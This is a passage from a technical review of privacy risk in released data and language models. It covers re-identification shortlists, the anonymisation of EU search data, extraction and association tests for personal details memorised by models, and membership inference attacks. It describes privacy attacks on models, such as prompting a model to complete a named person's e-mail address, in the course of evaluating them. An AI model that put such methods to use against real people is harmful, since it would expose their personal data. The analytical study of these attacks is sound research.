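| Keywords | 1 | 97.3% | 4 | 87.2% |
| Text about the case | 1 | 99.4% | 1 | 96.4% |

A released text that is nearly anonymous to one attacker can identify the person to another. Masking quasi-identifiers helped against an attacker who had keywords, but barely helped against one who had text about the case. Huang and colleagues compare the shortlist to the group of k people in k-anonymity, except that no one has to choose quasi-identifiers to form the shortlist.

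The comparison with k-anonymity can be misleading, because the people on a shortlist are not equally likely to be the right person. In a test on descriptions of about 400 famous people, the median shortlist had 120 names, which in k-anonymity would mean a success rate below 1%. Yet the attack's first guess was right 47% of the time. The shortlist was long because it also had to include the right person in most of the cases where the attack did badly. Huang and colleagues warn against treating one divided by the shortlist's length as the probability of re-identification. A publisher should therefore also report how often the first guess is right.

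A long shortlist also doesn't rule out a better attack. The 95% applies only to the attack, candidates and background information that the tester used. In a test on blog posts, Huang and colleagues set the cutoff for an attacker with ten earlier posts by each blogger, then gave the attacker only one. The shortlist then contained the right blogger 83.5% of the time. This approach removes the need to list identifying facts, but the tester has to specify the attacker's method, candidates and background information.

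One could apply the method to a language model by prompting the model with many facts and using it to rank names. A short list of candidates would show that the model can connect the facts to a person, but not whether it learned the connection from that person's data.

### Search queries under the Digital Markets Act

The European Commission has relied on a fixed list of quasi-identifiers for text. The Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, requires Google's parent company, Alphabet, to share anonymised search data with rival search engines. The Commission's July 2026 anonymisation rules require each combination of language, location and device type to cover at least 1,000 signed-in users. The combination does not include the query itself. *Anonymous in Name Only* (Sánchez, Manzanares-Salor and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) quotes the Commission's reasoning that the query text is not a quasi-identifier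 because an attacker is unlikely to know it exactly.

Under the Commission's filter, software looks for names, addresses and other identifiers in each query, and treats the remaining words one by one. Alphabet must remove the query if any of these identifiers or words has not appeared in searches by at least 50 signed-in users. It must also remove unusually long queries.

Two studies from November 2026 tested data that had been through this process. Sánchez and colleagues looked at six months of Irish searches, about 4.87 billion records, and found that 18% contained a query that appeared only once. Taking location, language and device into account raised the share of unique records to 24%, and adding the date raised it to 44%. Most of these records probably identify nobody, since a unique query may just be an unusual wording of a common question, such as one about the weather. But the figures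 show that a group of 1,000 users gives little protection once the attacker can read the query.

Sánchez and colleagues then searched the Spanish data for unique queries containing phrases such as "my name is", and found 421,314. They had Google's Gemini model rank these by how rare the names were, and checked the first 100 against public sources. They report identifying about a dozen people, including a woman who had written that she had been mistreated. Many full names got past the filter because the software did not recognise them as names and each word in them was common enough to pass. Some telephone numbers got through in the same way, as groups of three digits.

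These results show that the filter fails for some people, but not how often. The 100 queries were the most promising of more than 400,000, and Sánchez and colleagues had no account data to confirm their matches. Alphabet, whose stricter proposal the Commission had rejected, supplied the data and paid the expenses.

d'Entremont and colleagues, whom Alphabet also funded, mostly worked in the opposite direction, from a known person to that person's searches. They collected public information about 98,501 people, many of them speakers at conferences, including their employers, home towns, languages and travel dates. Language models then looked for searches that fitted each profile. A visitor to a conference might, for instance, log in to a university in another region or look up the opening hours of a library at home.

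This produced 1,972 suspected matches, which Alphabet checked against its account records. Alphabet confirmed at least one search for 93 people, or 0.094% of those targeted. Each success took about three hours of work, costing roughly €105. The attackers worked out from public facts what a person was likely to search for, without knowing the wording of any query beforehand, so the Commission's argument about exact wording does not cover this kind of attack.

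Of the suspected matches that Alphabet could confirm or rule out, 5.7% were correct, and an attacker without access to Google's accounts couldn't tell which. d'Entremont and colleagues conclude that the risk of identity disclosure is insignificant, because the rate of 0.094% is below the limit of 0.47% that they had calculated. That limit allows for five separate teams of attackers and assumes that contracts and audits would deter many attempts. If all the matches that Alphabet couldn't confirm or rule out were correct, the rate would be 0.867%, which is above the limit, though they reasonably consider this unlikely.

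The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Sánchez and colleagues found most of the people they identified through names the filter had missed, and d'Entremont and colleagues deliberately did not look for such names. d'Entremont's team also made only 24 attempts to identify a person from searches. These produced two suspected matches, and Alphabet checked neither because it accepted only batches of ten or more. The 0.094% therefore measures one kind of attack on people with detailed public profiles. It also excludes attackers like Ruth's neighbour, because the study's ethics approval barred the team from targeting anyone they knew.

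## How to tell memorised personal data from a good guess

Suppose an attacker gives a language model the words "Ruth Miller's e-mail address is" and the model continues with the right address. The model may have memorised the address from a training document, or it may have guessed it by putting her name in front of "@gmail.com", because many people have addresses like that. The attacker gets Ruth's address in both cases, but a model that guessed it would have produced it even if her data had not been in the training set.

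Researchers disagree widely about whether recovered personal data is more often memorised or guessed. In the strictest study, on multilingual models, researchers recovered only about 1% of the e-mail addresses they tested and concluded that nearly all of those were guesses. Another study reports that an English model reproduced almost 20%. Both may be right about their own models, since some of the English results, especially for telephone numbers, are hard to explain as guessing.

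### What the tests count as a success

In 2021 Carlini and colleagues extracted names, telephone numbers and e-mail addresses from GPT-2 by querying it. Later work found more severe memorisation in larger models, according to *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026). In 2023 Lukas and colleagues classified the attacks on personal data and found that leakage grew with model size and with repetition in the training data. They also found that neither differential privacy nor removing personal details before training stopped it completely.

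The most common extraction test is verbatim completion. The tester gives the model the text that comes just before, say, a telephone number in a training document. The model continues with the most probable token at each step, and the test succeeds if the exact number appears. This suits an auditor who has the training data, but a real attacker would rarely have the document with only the number missing.

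An association test is closer than a completion test to what a stranger could do. The tester gives the model only a name, or a name and one other fact, and checks whether the model adds the right address or number. Huang, Shao and Chang distinguished the two tests in 2022 and found that models were worse at association than at completion.

Both tests usually look at a single, most probable answer, which can miss a memorised number. Suppose a model gives each correct digit of a ten-digit number a probability of 0.4, but always gives some wrong digit 0.5. The most probable answer is then wrong. If the tester instead lets the model pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, the whole number has a chance of 0.4^10, or about 1 in 9,500, on each attempt. Let p be this chance and n the number of attempts. The probability of at least one success is

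1 − (1 − p)^n

The model has about a 65% chance of producing the number at least once in 10,000 attempts. Random digits would have about a one in a million chance of matching it in as many attempts, so the model has learned something about the number.

None of these tests includes a baseline by default. Liu and colleagues compare the standard definitions of several attacks. They give a baseline of one half for a membership test and, for inferring an attribute, the chance of guessing correctly from the general distribution. They list no baseline for extraction, because an extraction test measures only whether the model outputs the text.

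Measuring memorised personal data therefore requires a baseline. Ideally, a developer would retrain the model without Ruth's documents and repeat the test, but doing this for every person would be far too expensive. Researchers use cheaper substitutes, such as addresses the model never saw, a different name in the same prompt, or another model that never saw the data.

### How much of the answer is already in the prompt

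Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measured how much of each answer the prompt revealed. They tested three multilingual models from 2021 and 2022, known as mGPT, with 560 million, 1.3 billion and 13 billion parameters. The developers had trained all three on mC4, a public collection of web text, so Luo and colleagues could check the training data. They took about 48,750 sets from it, each containing a name, an e-mail address and a telephone number, in 32 languages.

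Their overlap score is the length of the longest run of characters that the prompt and the answer share, divided by the length of the answer. They ignore capitalisation and punctuation. For an e-mail address, they score the parts before and after the @ separately, leave out endings such as ".com", and take the average of the two scores, weighted by length.

If the prompt is "Ruth Miller's e-mail address is" and the answer is ruth.miller@gmail.com, all ten letters of "ruthmiller" are in the prompt, so the part before the @ scores 1. The prompt also contains "mail", which is four of the five letters of "gmail", so that part scores 0.8. Weighted by length, the overlap is (10 × 1 + 5 × 0.8) / 15, or 0.93. If Ruth's address were otter1952@yahoo.com, the overlap would be only 0.21, and a model that produced the address would be much more likely to have memorised it.

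For verbatim completion, Luo and colleagues gave the models the 100 tokens before each address or number.

| Model | Addresses completed | Mean overlap, hits and misses | Numbers completed | Mean overlap, hits and misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 13B | 1.08% (527) | 0.90 and 0.50 | 0.23% (118) | 0.85 and 0.18 |
| mGPT 1.3B | 0.75% (364) | 0.89 and 0.50 | 0.19% (91) | 0.84 and 0.18 |
| mGPT 560M | 0.23% (111) | 0.90 and 0.50 | 0.03% (17) | 0.89 and 0.18 |

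When Luo and colleagues counted only addresses with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate was close to zero in every language. Many of the telephone numbers followed a fax number or an extension that differed by a digit or two. Half of the largest model's 118 correct numbers were French, which they attributed to many nearly identical numbers in the French text.

The association tests produced even less. The largest model gave the right e-mail address in 172 attempts (0.06%), and 143 of those addresses were at Gmail. Across the three models, about 80% of the addresses recovered from names were Gmail addresses, and most of these closely followed the person's name. In languages with non-Latin alphabets, the models succeeded only when the prompt gave the name in Latin letters. The few correct telephone numbers were all Russian, and each appeared within an e-mail address in the prompt.

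### Addresses the models had never seen

A high overlap doesn't prove that the model guessed. Ruth's address might appear in forty training documents, and the model might have memorised it even though it matches her name. A test that discards every high-overlap answer would miss such cases, so the low-overlap successes give only a minimum for how much the model has memorised.

Luo and colleagues provide better evidence with a second set of 16,826 examples, from which they removed every address that appeared in the training data. At each level of overlap, the models completed seen addresses about as often as unseen ones. The completion rate for unseen addresses is close to a proper baseline for guessing.

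However, a gain of roughly zero over thousands of people does not rule out some memorisation. If the model completed about 1% of the unseen addresses, sampling error alone would be about 0.15 percentage points in either direction, enough to hide about 75 memorised addresses among the 48,750. Luo and colleagues also stopped each answer after 15 tokens, so their test may have missed some long addresses.

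A few of the paper's results look like memorisation. The largest model completed one Belarusian e-mail address with an overlap of 0 and one English telephone number with an overlap of 0.2. The 1.3-billion model completed a Lithuanian telephone number with an overlap of 0. These are hard to guess, unless they are placeholders such as 123 456 7890. The paper's statement that correct telephone numbers occurred only at high overlap is therefore slightly too strong, although correct numbers at low overlap are very rare.

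Luo and colleagues also asked the models to list addresses and telephone numbers without naming anybody. About 0.28% of the telephone numbers from the largest model were real, which they call negligible, but that was still 2,074 numbers. The percentage means little without a baseline, because random digits will also match some real numbers where many of the possible numbers are in use. A stranger who receives such a list can't tell which numbers are real or whose they are.

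Luo and colleagues ran eight kinds of membership test on about 24,500 passages containing e-mail addresses, in 25 languages. They scored each test by how often it ranked a training passage above one from outside the training data, so 0.5 is chance. The scores were between 0.50 and 0.60, with an average of 0.525 for English on the largest model. These scores slightly overstate how well the tests work, because the researchers replaced any score below 0.5 with one the same distance above it. With 500 passages of each kind per language, pure guessing would then average about 0.515. When they allowed false alarms on 1% of outside passages, the tests detected between 1.3% and 1.7% of the training passages.

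### English models that reproduce more

In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) report much more memorisation. They tested Pythia, a family of models from 2023 trained on the Pile, an open collection of mostly English text. They used software to search the Pile for e-mail addresses, IP addresses (which identify devices on a network) and North American telephone numbers, then checked a random sample of the results by hand and found 483 genuine examples. Given up to 80 tokens of the preceding text, the largest model they tested (6.9 billion parameters) reproduced 13.6% of these examples exactly, and the smallest (160 million) reproduced 2.7%.

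The percentages for each type imply that the 13.6% consists of 42 of 214 e-mail addresses, 18 of 127 IP addresses and 6 of 142 telephone numbers. These numbers are small, and Subramani and colleagues sampled separately from five kinds of text, so the rates may not hold for the Pile as a whole.

Subramani and colleagues don't measure overlap or compare with unseen addresses, so some of the 42 e-mail addresses were probably guesses. They also give partial credit for similar strings, which makes a baseline even more necessary. A model that writes the wrong name before "@gmail.com" may get half the characters right and still disclose nothing. Their average score of 0.34 with only ten tokens of context is therefore weak evidence of memorisation.

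*Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (Nazare, Profico and colleagues, 2026) uses examples from the web pages in the Pile. Luo and colleagues had repeated their own test on the same model, GPT-J from 2021, using Enron company e-mails that are also in the Pile. The table compares the success rates for e-mail addresses.

| Study | Model | Source of addresses | Completed | Check for guessing |
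|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | mGPT 13B | mC4, 32 languages | 1.1% | Overlap and unseen addresses |
| Luo and colleagues | GPT-J 6B | Enron e-mails | 0.95% | Overlap |
| Subramani and colleagues | Pythia 6.9B | Five parts of the Pile | 19.6% | None |
| Nazare and colleagues | GPT-J 6B | Web pages in the Pile | 15.5% | Translated and reworded prompts |

The two GPT-J results differ by a factor of sixteen, so the choice of model can't be the main explanation for that gap. The text probably matters more. A contact address at the foot of a website may appear on hundreds of its pages, which gives a model many chances to memorise it. Nazare and colleagues also used longer, 200-token prompts, but Subramani and colleagues found a similar rate with 80 tokens.

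Some of these contact details may not be personal data. The e-mail address of a company's press office is genuine, so it would pass a hand check, but reproducing it discloses little about anyone.

### What translation reveals

Nazare and colleagues tested whether a model that has memorised something in English will also reveal it in another language. They translated each prompt into French, Italian, Spanish and German. They then searched the web for a sample of these translations, to check that the models could not have seen them, and found no matches.

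Nazare and colleagues' most striking result is for Twitter handles (account names). Llama 3.2 3B, a model from 2024, completed 548 of 9,005 handles from the English prompts and 501 from the Italian ones. They interpret this as memorised content that crosses between languages. However, this result can't distinguish memorisation from guessing, because many people base their handle on their name, which stays the same in translation. A model that guesses from names would do about as well in Italian as in English. Nazare and colleagues also could not confirm that Llama's developers had trained it on these pages.

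The telephone numbers are better evidence. GPT-J, which did train on these pages, correctly completed 495 of 3,000 numbers from the English prompts but only 18 from the French ones. Any names or digits in the prompt should have stayed the same in translation, so if GPT-J had been working out the numbers from them, it should have completed far more than 18. GPT-J is mainly an English model, but weak French is unlikely to explain the whole drop, since it still wrote a telephone number for 1,547 of the French prompts. The most likely explanation is that it had memorised most of the 495 numbers together with the English words around them.

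Rewording the prompts in English also helped to separate the two explanations. It cut the number of successes for Twitter handles and e-mail addresses to about a quarter to a third of what it had been. This too suggests that the exact wording mattered, though the rewording also changed the order of the people and organisations in the text, which may have weakened some hints.

These results imply that an attacker who has the original English page can recover a number that an attacker with a French summary of it can't. Measured disclosure therefore depends on the prompts, and anyone who reports a rate of memorisation should also report how closely the prompts followed the training text.

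### Patients' names in fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning could be riskier than pre-training, because hospitals and companies often fine-tune models on confidential records. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) studied names that appear in a model's fine-tuning inputs but not in the outputs it is trained to write. In one task, they fine-tuned a model to write follow-up plans from German hospital discharge reports. They then gave the model the text before a patient's name and checked whether it continued with the name.

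The same tests, run on the models before fine-tuning, provide a baseline. On a collection of artificial financial documents, Llama 3.2 1B completed 3,402 names before fine-tuning and 3,601 afterwards. The gain was only 199, and the number of different names fell slightly. Without the baseline, a reader could mistake all 3,601 completions for memorised data. On a smaller collection of pathology reports, the model completed no names before or after fine-tuning.

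For the discharge reports, Szep and colleagues made the test easier by also supplying the first letter of the name. The model completed 25 names before fine-tuning and 91 afterwards. But each total includes only 15 different names, so the fine-tuned model was repeating the same few names more often. Over several training runs, the average was about 46 completions and 14 different names.

They also counted how often the model produced the name of anybody in the reports without being given a first letter. The untuned model did this 1,940 times, although it had not been trained on the reports. Ordinary fine-tuning gave an average of 1,562, and fine-tuning with differential privacy gave 327. Since the untuned model scored highest, most of these matches can't be memorisation. A common German name will match somebody in a collection of more than 26,000 reports.

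Some larger increases are harder to dismiss. For Qwen3 1.7B, fine-tuning raised this count from 3,272 to 9,185 and tripled the number of different names to 4,626. But fine-tuning also teaches a model where German names usually occur in a hospital report, and a model that writes more names will match more patients by luck. A fairer baseline would be the same model fine-tuned on another hospital's reports. If that model matched far fewer of the first hospital's patients, the difference would be good evidence of memorisation.

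After fine-tuning models on discharge summaries, Boutet and colleagues found clearer signs of memorisation than Szep and colleagues did. The two results do not conflict, because most of Boutet and colleagues' models were trained to predict patients' details and none of Szep and colleagues' were.

### Comparing true facts with false ones

A telephone number is either right or wrong, and few people would guess it. A baseline is harder to set for an occupation or a birthplace. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) introduces a dataset for this purpose called WikiMem, which contains sentence templates for 243 kinds of facts about people, taken from Wikidata, the database associated with Wikipedia.

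For each person and kind of fact, WikiMem compares the probability the model assigns to a sentence with the true value against the probabilities it assigns to 100 sentences with other values, without having the model generate text. A model might assign a high probability to "judge" as anyone's occupation, so Staufer adjusts the score for what the model would predict about an unspecified person and about people with similar names. He creates the similar names by rearranging letters, for example turning "Jane Doe" into "Enaj Doe".

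Write NLL(h, v) for the negative logarithm of the probability of the sentence with name h and value v, so a lower NLL means a more probable sentence. Let h₀ be an unspecified person, and h′ a similar name. The score is

s(h, v) = [NLL(h₀, v) − NLL(h, v)] − α × average over h′ of [NLL(h₀, v) − NLL(h′, v)]

Staufer sets α to 1. The terms for the unspecified person then cancel, which leaves

s(h, v) = average over h′ of NLL(h′, v) − NLL(h, v)

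So the score depends only on the comparison with similar names. Suppose a model gives "judge" a probability of 6% after both Ruth's name and the altered versions of it, but gives "nurse" 4% after her name and 1% after the altered versions. "Judge" is more probable, but its score is 0, while the score for "nurse" is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. If "nurse" also scores higher than every other value, it counts as a success in WikiMem.

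This baseline is sensible but imperfect, because "Enaj" no longer looks like a woman's name. If a model infers something about Jane from her first name alone, it may not make the same inference from the altered name, and the score could count a guess as memorisation.

Staufer tested 15 models on the occupation, language, birthplace, sex and citizenship of 200 people, half of them well known and half less so, wording each fact in eleven ways. Llama 3.1-8B, from 2024, had a rate of 38.8% for the well-known people and 22.4% for the others. Among the nine models whose rates he lists, 22.4% was the highest rate for lesser-known people and about 4% was the lowest. Even the lesser-known people have Wikidata entries, so they aren't typical members of the public.

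The result depends heavily on how strict the rule is. The paper describes its strict rule in two ways, as the percentage of wordings that succeed and as a requirement that all eleven succeed. Under a lenient rule, where one successful wording is enough, the rate for well-known people in Llama 3.1-8B is above 80%. Staufer notes that the lenient rule may suit European law better, since an attacker needs only one wording that works. But it also makes lucky successes more common. If a true value had a 1% chance of coming first by luck in each wording, and the wordings were independent, the chance of at least one success in eleven would be about 10%.

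The rates fell in every model when the prompt included up to four true facts about the person. Staufer's explanation is that the extra facts make several continuations plausible, so the true one gets a smaller share of the probability. The baseline could also explain the drop. If a prompt says that someone is an American rapper born in New York, a model can guess that the person speaks English, whatever their name. If the prompts with altered names include the same facts, the model can guess equally well for them, and the score falls. The lower rate would then correctly measure how little the name itself contributes.

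### People who are not famous

Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, adapted WikiMem for commercial models. They let 303 ordinary EU residents test what GPT-4o, a model from 2024, would generate about them. Participants chose which facts to test and judged the answers, and 45% of the model's top answers were correct.

| Fact | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 94% |
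| Sexual orientation | 84% |
| Eye colour | 72% |
| Place of birth | 38% |
| Occupation | 7% |
| Date of birth | 4% |
| Height | 0% |
| Medical condition (9 people) | 0% |
| Telephone number (4 people) | 0% |

The model did best on facts that are easy to guess, such as sex, which most first names indicate, and sexual orientation, since most people are heterosexual. GPT-4o was right for seven of the eight people who asked how many people they had killed, presumably because it answered zero. Participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background reported 50% accuracy, compared with 28% for those who didn't.

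Staufer and Morehouse argue that guessing can't explain everything, since the model was often right about less common traits such as blue eyes. But their test gave the model a hint. GPT-4o scores only text that it writes itself, so they gave it the first two letters of the true answer, mixed with random pairs of letters, and asked it to complete the word. Every random pair included a vowel, so the model received "bl" only if the participant's true answer began with it. Comparing the answers with those for "this person" should remove some of this advantage, but probably not all.

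WikiMem gives nearly the opposite result for sex. Staufer found low rates, which fell almost to zero in a version of Llama 3.1-8B trained to follow instructions. He suspects that the developers added restrictions. Another possibility is that similar names often suggest the same sex, so the true name adds little. A model can be 94% accurate on a fact and still do barely better than a good baseline.

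*Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the output alone can't show whether a model memorised a fact, inferred it or guessed it from how common it is. The paper makes an exception for facts with very many possible values. A random guess at someone's full date of birth has less than a 1 in 35,000 chance of being right, so a correct date for a public figure suggests that the model learned it from training data.

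The newest models they tested were Grok-3 and GPT-5, both from 2025, which they tested only on public figures and invented names. On the public figures, these two had average F1 scores of 0.54 and 0.47, higher than the small open models and well above the 0.16 of the weakest. The larger commercial models often gave a correct date of birth, but the automatic scoring also accepted answers that were only similar in meaning, and a wrong date may be similar enough to pass.

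None of the models in these studies dates from 2026, so the percentages can't be applied directly to current systems. Newer commercial models are also harder to test. Liu and colleagues list GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude among the services that don't reveal token probabilities, while the older GPT-4 showed them for the 20 most likely tokens. Without these probabilities, an outside tester has to estimate a small chance of extraction by asking the same question many times.

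Many chatbots can also search the web, so a correct answer may come from a search rather than from memorised data or a guess. *Dear Chatbots, Don't Fuel Data Broker-Driven Doxxing* (Sherman, 2026) describes a test by the technology site Futurism in which Grok reportedly gave correct, current home addresses for at least 10 of 33 people who weren't public figures. Those people lost some privacy wherever the addresses came from. But if Grok found the addresses through a web search, retraining the model without them would not stop it from disclosing them.

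## Whether membership tests measure a disclosure of personal data

A membership test that reliably detected a letter about Ruth would show that the developer had used her data, whereas a correct guess at her e-mail address would not. In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) describe these tests as the de facto standard for measuring privacy leaks in machine learning, and argue that relying on them can exaggerate the risk. They have a point, because learning that a text was in the training set often reveals nothing new about the person in it. But their argument also requires more certainty than other measures of disclosure do.

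### Comparing a model with reference models

The simplest membership test uses the model's loss on a text, which is the average of −log(probability) over the text's tokens. Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so a low loss suggests membership. However, some texts have a low loss in every model. A standard appointment reminder is easy to predict and a list of unusual surnames is hard, whether or not the model trained on them.

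Stronger tests allow for this by using reference models, which the tester trains in the same way as the target model. In the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), each reference model trains on a random half of a large collection, so about half of them train on any given text. For example, the models that trained on a letter about Ruth might have an average loss of 2.8 on it and the others an average of 3.0, with the losses in each group following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. A loss of 2.75 from the target model would then be about 20 times as likely if it had trained on the letter as if it hadn't.

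### Why false alarms matter more than average accuracy

Researchers often summarise a test by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that it ranks a random training text above a random text from outside. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Averages like this can hide whether a test gives any answers an attacker can rely on. A test that flags 10% of the training texts and nothing else is right 55% of the time on equal numbers of training and outside texts. A test with a 55% chance of being right about each text has the same accuracy, but an attacker can't rely on any of its answers.

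It is therefore better to report the true positive rate (TPR), the share of training texts that a test flags, at a low false positive rate (FPR), the share of outside texts that it flags. If p is the share of candidates that were in the training set, the chance that a flagged text really was in it is

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

A membership test run on 10,000 candidate texts, 100 (1%) of which were in the training set, might detect 10 of those 100. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags 99 of the 9,900 texts that were not in the training set, so a positive result is correct about 9% of the time. If the rate is 0.1%, it wrongly flags about 10, and a positive result is correct about 50% of the time.

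Jebreel and colleagues require a precision of at least 95% when 10% of the candidates are members. By the formula, the true positive rate must then be at least 171 times the false positive rate. No test can achieve this at a false positive rate of 1%, because even a test that detected every member would have a precision of only 92%. Recent studies of the strongest attacks often use rates of 0.1% or lower, but the figures below for fine-tuned language models use 1%, so they can't show whether a test meets the standard.

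The result also depends on what the attacker already knows. If a hospital fine-tuned a model on half of its patients' letters, someone who knows that Ruth was a patient there starts with a 50% probability that her letter was used, rather than 1%. A test that detects 10% of members with a false positive rate of 1% is then right about 91% of the time when it flags her letter.

### Domingo-Ferrer's two conditions

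Domingo-Ferrer regards membership disclosure as weaker than identity or attribute disclosure, because the attacker neither links a record to a person nor learns a sensitive value. In his example, Alice wants to know whether a model's training data included her neighbour Neil, and she finds that it included a record matching what she knows about him. Unless the training data covers the whole population, the record may belong to someone else who matches, so Neil can plausibly deny that it is his. If the data does cover the whole population, Alice already knew that Neil was in it.

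Alice might still try to infer Neil's income from the matching records, but she can be certain of it only if those records all show the same income, or nearly the same. Domingo-Ferrer concludes that an attacker can infer an unknown attribute with certainty only if the training set has complete coverage and the matching records agree on that attribute, and that few training sets meet both conditions. A developer can also prevent such inferences by training on a sample or by enforcing l-diversity.

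Jebreel and colleagues list these conditions among the requirements for a genuine threat. The attack must also be reliable and affordable, and it must work on a model that is accurate enough to deploy and doesn't overfit, meaning the model performs about as well on new data as on its training data. They reviewed the most cited attacks on classifiers, not on language models. None of the training sets covered a whole population, so they conclude that none of the attacks could reveal a sensitive attribute with certainty. Better attacks could not change this conclusion, because it depends only on the data.

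### How certain an attacker needs to be

Statisticians usually recognise a disclosure risk even when the attacker can't be certain. For example, k-anonymity limits the chance of picking the right record to 1/k. Jebreel and colleagues themselves use a weaker standard than certainty when they write that an effective attack should significantly shift the attacker's prior belief. If a test raises the chance that Neil attended an HIV clinic from 1% to 50%, he can still deny it, but an employer may already have turned him down because of the result.

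Alice also doesn't need the sample to cover the whole population. If nobody else in the country matches what she knows about Neil, a matching record is his, however small the sample. The disclosure risk depends on the probability that a record unique in the sample is also unique in the population. Domingo-Ferrer cites a 1990 result by the statistician Chris Skinner that this probability falls as the sample becomes a smaller part of the population.

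It also depends on how rare the description is. In the National Academies' formula for sample-unique records, λ is the expected number of people in the population who match it and π the fraction of the population in the sample. Under the same statistical model, the number of matching people outside the sample follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ(1 − π). The probability that there are none is

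Pr(unique in population, given unique in sample) = e^(−λ(1−π))

| Expected number of matches (λ) | 1% sample | 20% sample | 90% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7% | 1.8% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 67% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 99.0% | 99.2% | 99.9% |

Sampling protects someone whose description fits several people, but barely protects someone whose description is very rare. Domingo-Ferrer's argument therefore works better for a table with a few coarse columns than for text, where it works badly because text often contains enough detail to fit only one person.

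### A text is not a row

Several people can share a row that gives only a decade of birth, a sex and a district, but a 300-word letter about Ruth's admission to hospital almost certainly describes only her. If a test reliably shows that this exact letter was in the training set, the set almost certainly contained Ruth's data rather than another patient's.

An attacker who has the exact text of a letter already knows what it contains, and learns from the test only that the developer used it. That can be harmful when the training data comes from people who share a sensitive trait, even if the text itself reveals nothing sensitive. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on forum posts by people with depression, and one of Ruth's posts is about tomatoes. Someone who has read the post and confirms that it was in the training data learns that she has depression. Finding the same post in the training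 data of a model that read most of the public web would reveal almost nothing.

An attacker who knows the facts but not the wording can only test a reworded version. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, replaced 5% of the tokens in training passages with others of similar meaning. At a cutoff that flagged 1% of unaltered texts from outside the training data, their reference-based test flagged fewer than 1% of the altered passages. This is limited evidence that rewording hides membership, because the test also did little better than chance on the original passages. Still, a negative result for one version of Ruth's letter does not prove that the model hasn't learned her diagnosis from another.

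### Testing one diagnosis after another

Domingo-Ferrer accepts that an attacker can infer an attribute through a series of membership tests. An attacker who knows everything in Neil's record except the diagnosis can test the record with cancer as the diagnosis, then with AIDS, and so on.

An attacker could try to infer which of ten equally likely diagnoses a person has by running a membership test on ten versions of their record, one for each diagnosis. Suppose the test flags the true version 10% of the time and each false version 1% of the time, with independent errors. If it flags exactly one version, that version has a 55% chance of being correct, up from 10% before the test. However, about 82% of the time the test flags none of the ten, and the attacker learns almost nothing.

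Domingo-Ferrer objects to the amount of computation required. The number of versions to test multiplies with each unknown attribute, and strong tests need several reference models. For free text, he considers it unreasonable to test every possible document, since finding a text with 64 bits of information by trial and error is as hard as guessing a 64-bit cryptographic key. This is true if the attacker knows nothing about the text. An attacker who knows that every letter from a hospital has the line "Diagnosis:" needs to vary only that line. If the hospital fine-tuned a public model, the attacker can use the public version as the reference for every candidate.

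Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, using random strings such as the hashes that programmers use to label files. For each string in the training data, they generated 127 others in the same format. A model can't use general knowledge to guess which of the 128 is real, so the generated strings serve as a baseline. For a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters, a test based on loss had an AUC of 0.586 on strings from the whole training set and 0.718 on those from GitHub. On strings from held-out data, the AUC was 0.503, close to the 0.5 expected by chance if the generated strings are a fair comparison.

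The same design would work for a randomly assigned patient number. A diagnosis is harder to test this way, because some diagnoses are more common than others and a model may assign the correct one a higher probability without having been trained on the patient's data.

### Pre-trained models

Duan and colleagues ran five kinds of membership test on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. The AUC stayed below 0.6 for every source of text except GitHub. The tests on passages containing e-mail addresses, described earlier, were similarly weak. Duan and colleagues suggest that a model retains little trace of most texts because it is trained on each one about once, among an enormous number of others. Texts outside the training set also resemble those in it. In an average Wikipedia article from outside the training set, over 30% of the seven-word sequences also appeared in the training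 data.

Earlier studies had reported AUCs above 0.7, but their texts from outside the training data were written after the developers had collected that data. When Duan and colleagues chose Wikipedia articles the same way, the AUC of their reference-based test on the largest model rose from 0.58 to 0.80, because the test was partly detecting when an article was written rather than whether the model had trained on it.

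These tests used at most one reference model, so a stronger attack might have done better. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained over 4,000 models with up to a billion parameters and ran LiRA with 128 reference models for each target. When the target was trained once on each text, and the amount of training text suited its size, the highest AUC was 0.699 and the largest model's was 0.553. For one model with 140 million parameters, repeating the training data raised the AUC from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

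The results for individual texts were unstable. Many training texts had about an even chance of a correct verdict, and retraining the model on the same data in a different order could reverse that verdict. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores, 713 were in the training set, but so were half of all the candidates. If only 1% of the candidates had been members, about 2.4% of the texts above the same cutoff would have been members.

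Hayes and colleagues then tried to extract those 713 texts by giving the model the first 50 tokens of each and calculating the probability that it would produce the next 50. An attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting even the easiest text. A membership test can therefore detect that a model was trained on a text that nobody could practically extract from it. This is a strong reason not to use membership as a substitute for extraction when measuring personal data.

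### Combining evidence from many documents

Membership tests work better when a tester combines many documents. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that existing tests succeed on language models only when this is done. This matters for personal data because a person such as Ruth may appear in forty documents.

*A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) presents an audit that can test a whole collection or list suspected members of the training set. It divides each document into passages, combines their evidence into a score so that a few strong passages count heavily, and compares that score with the scores of n documents known to be outside the training set. If c of the outside documents score at least as high, the document's p-value is (1 + c) / (n + 1).

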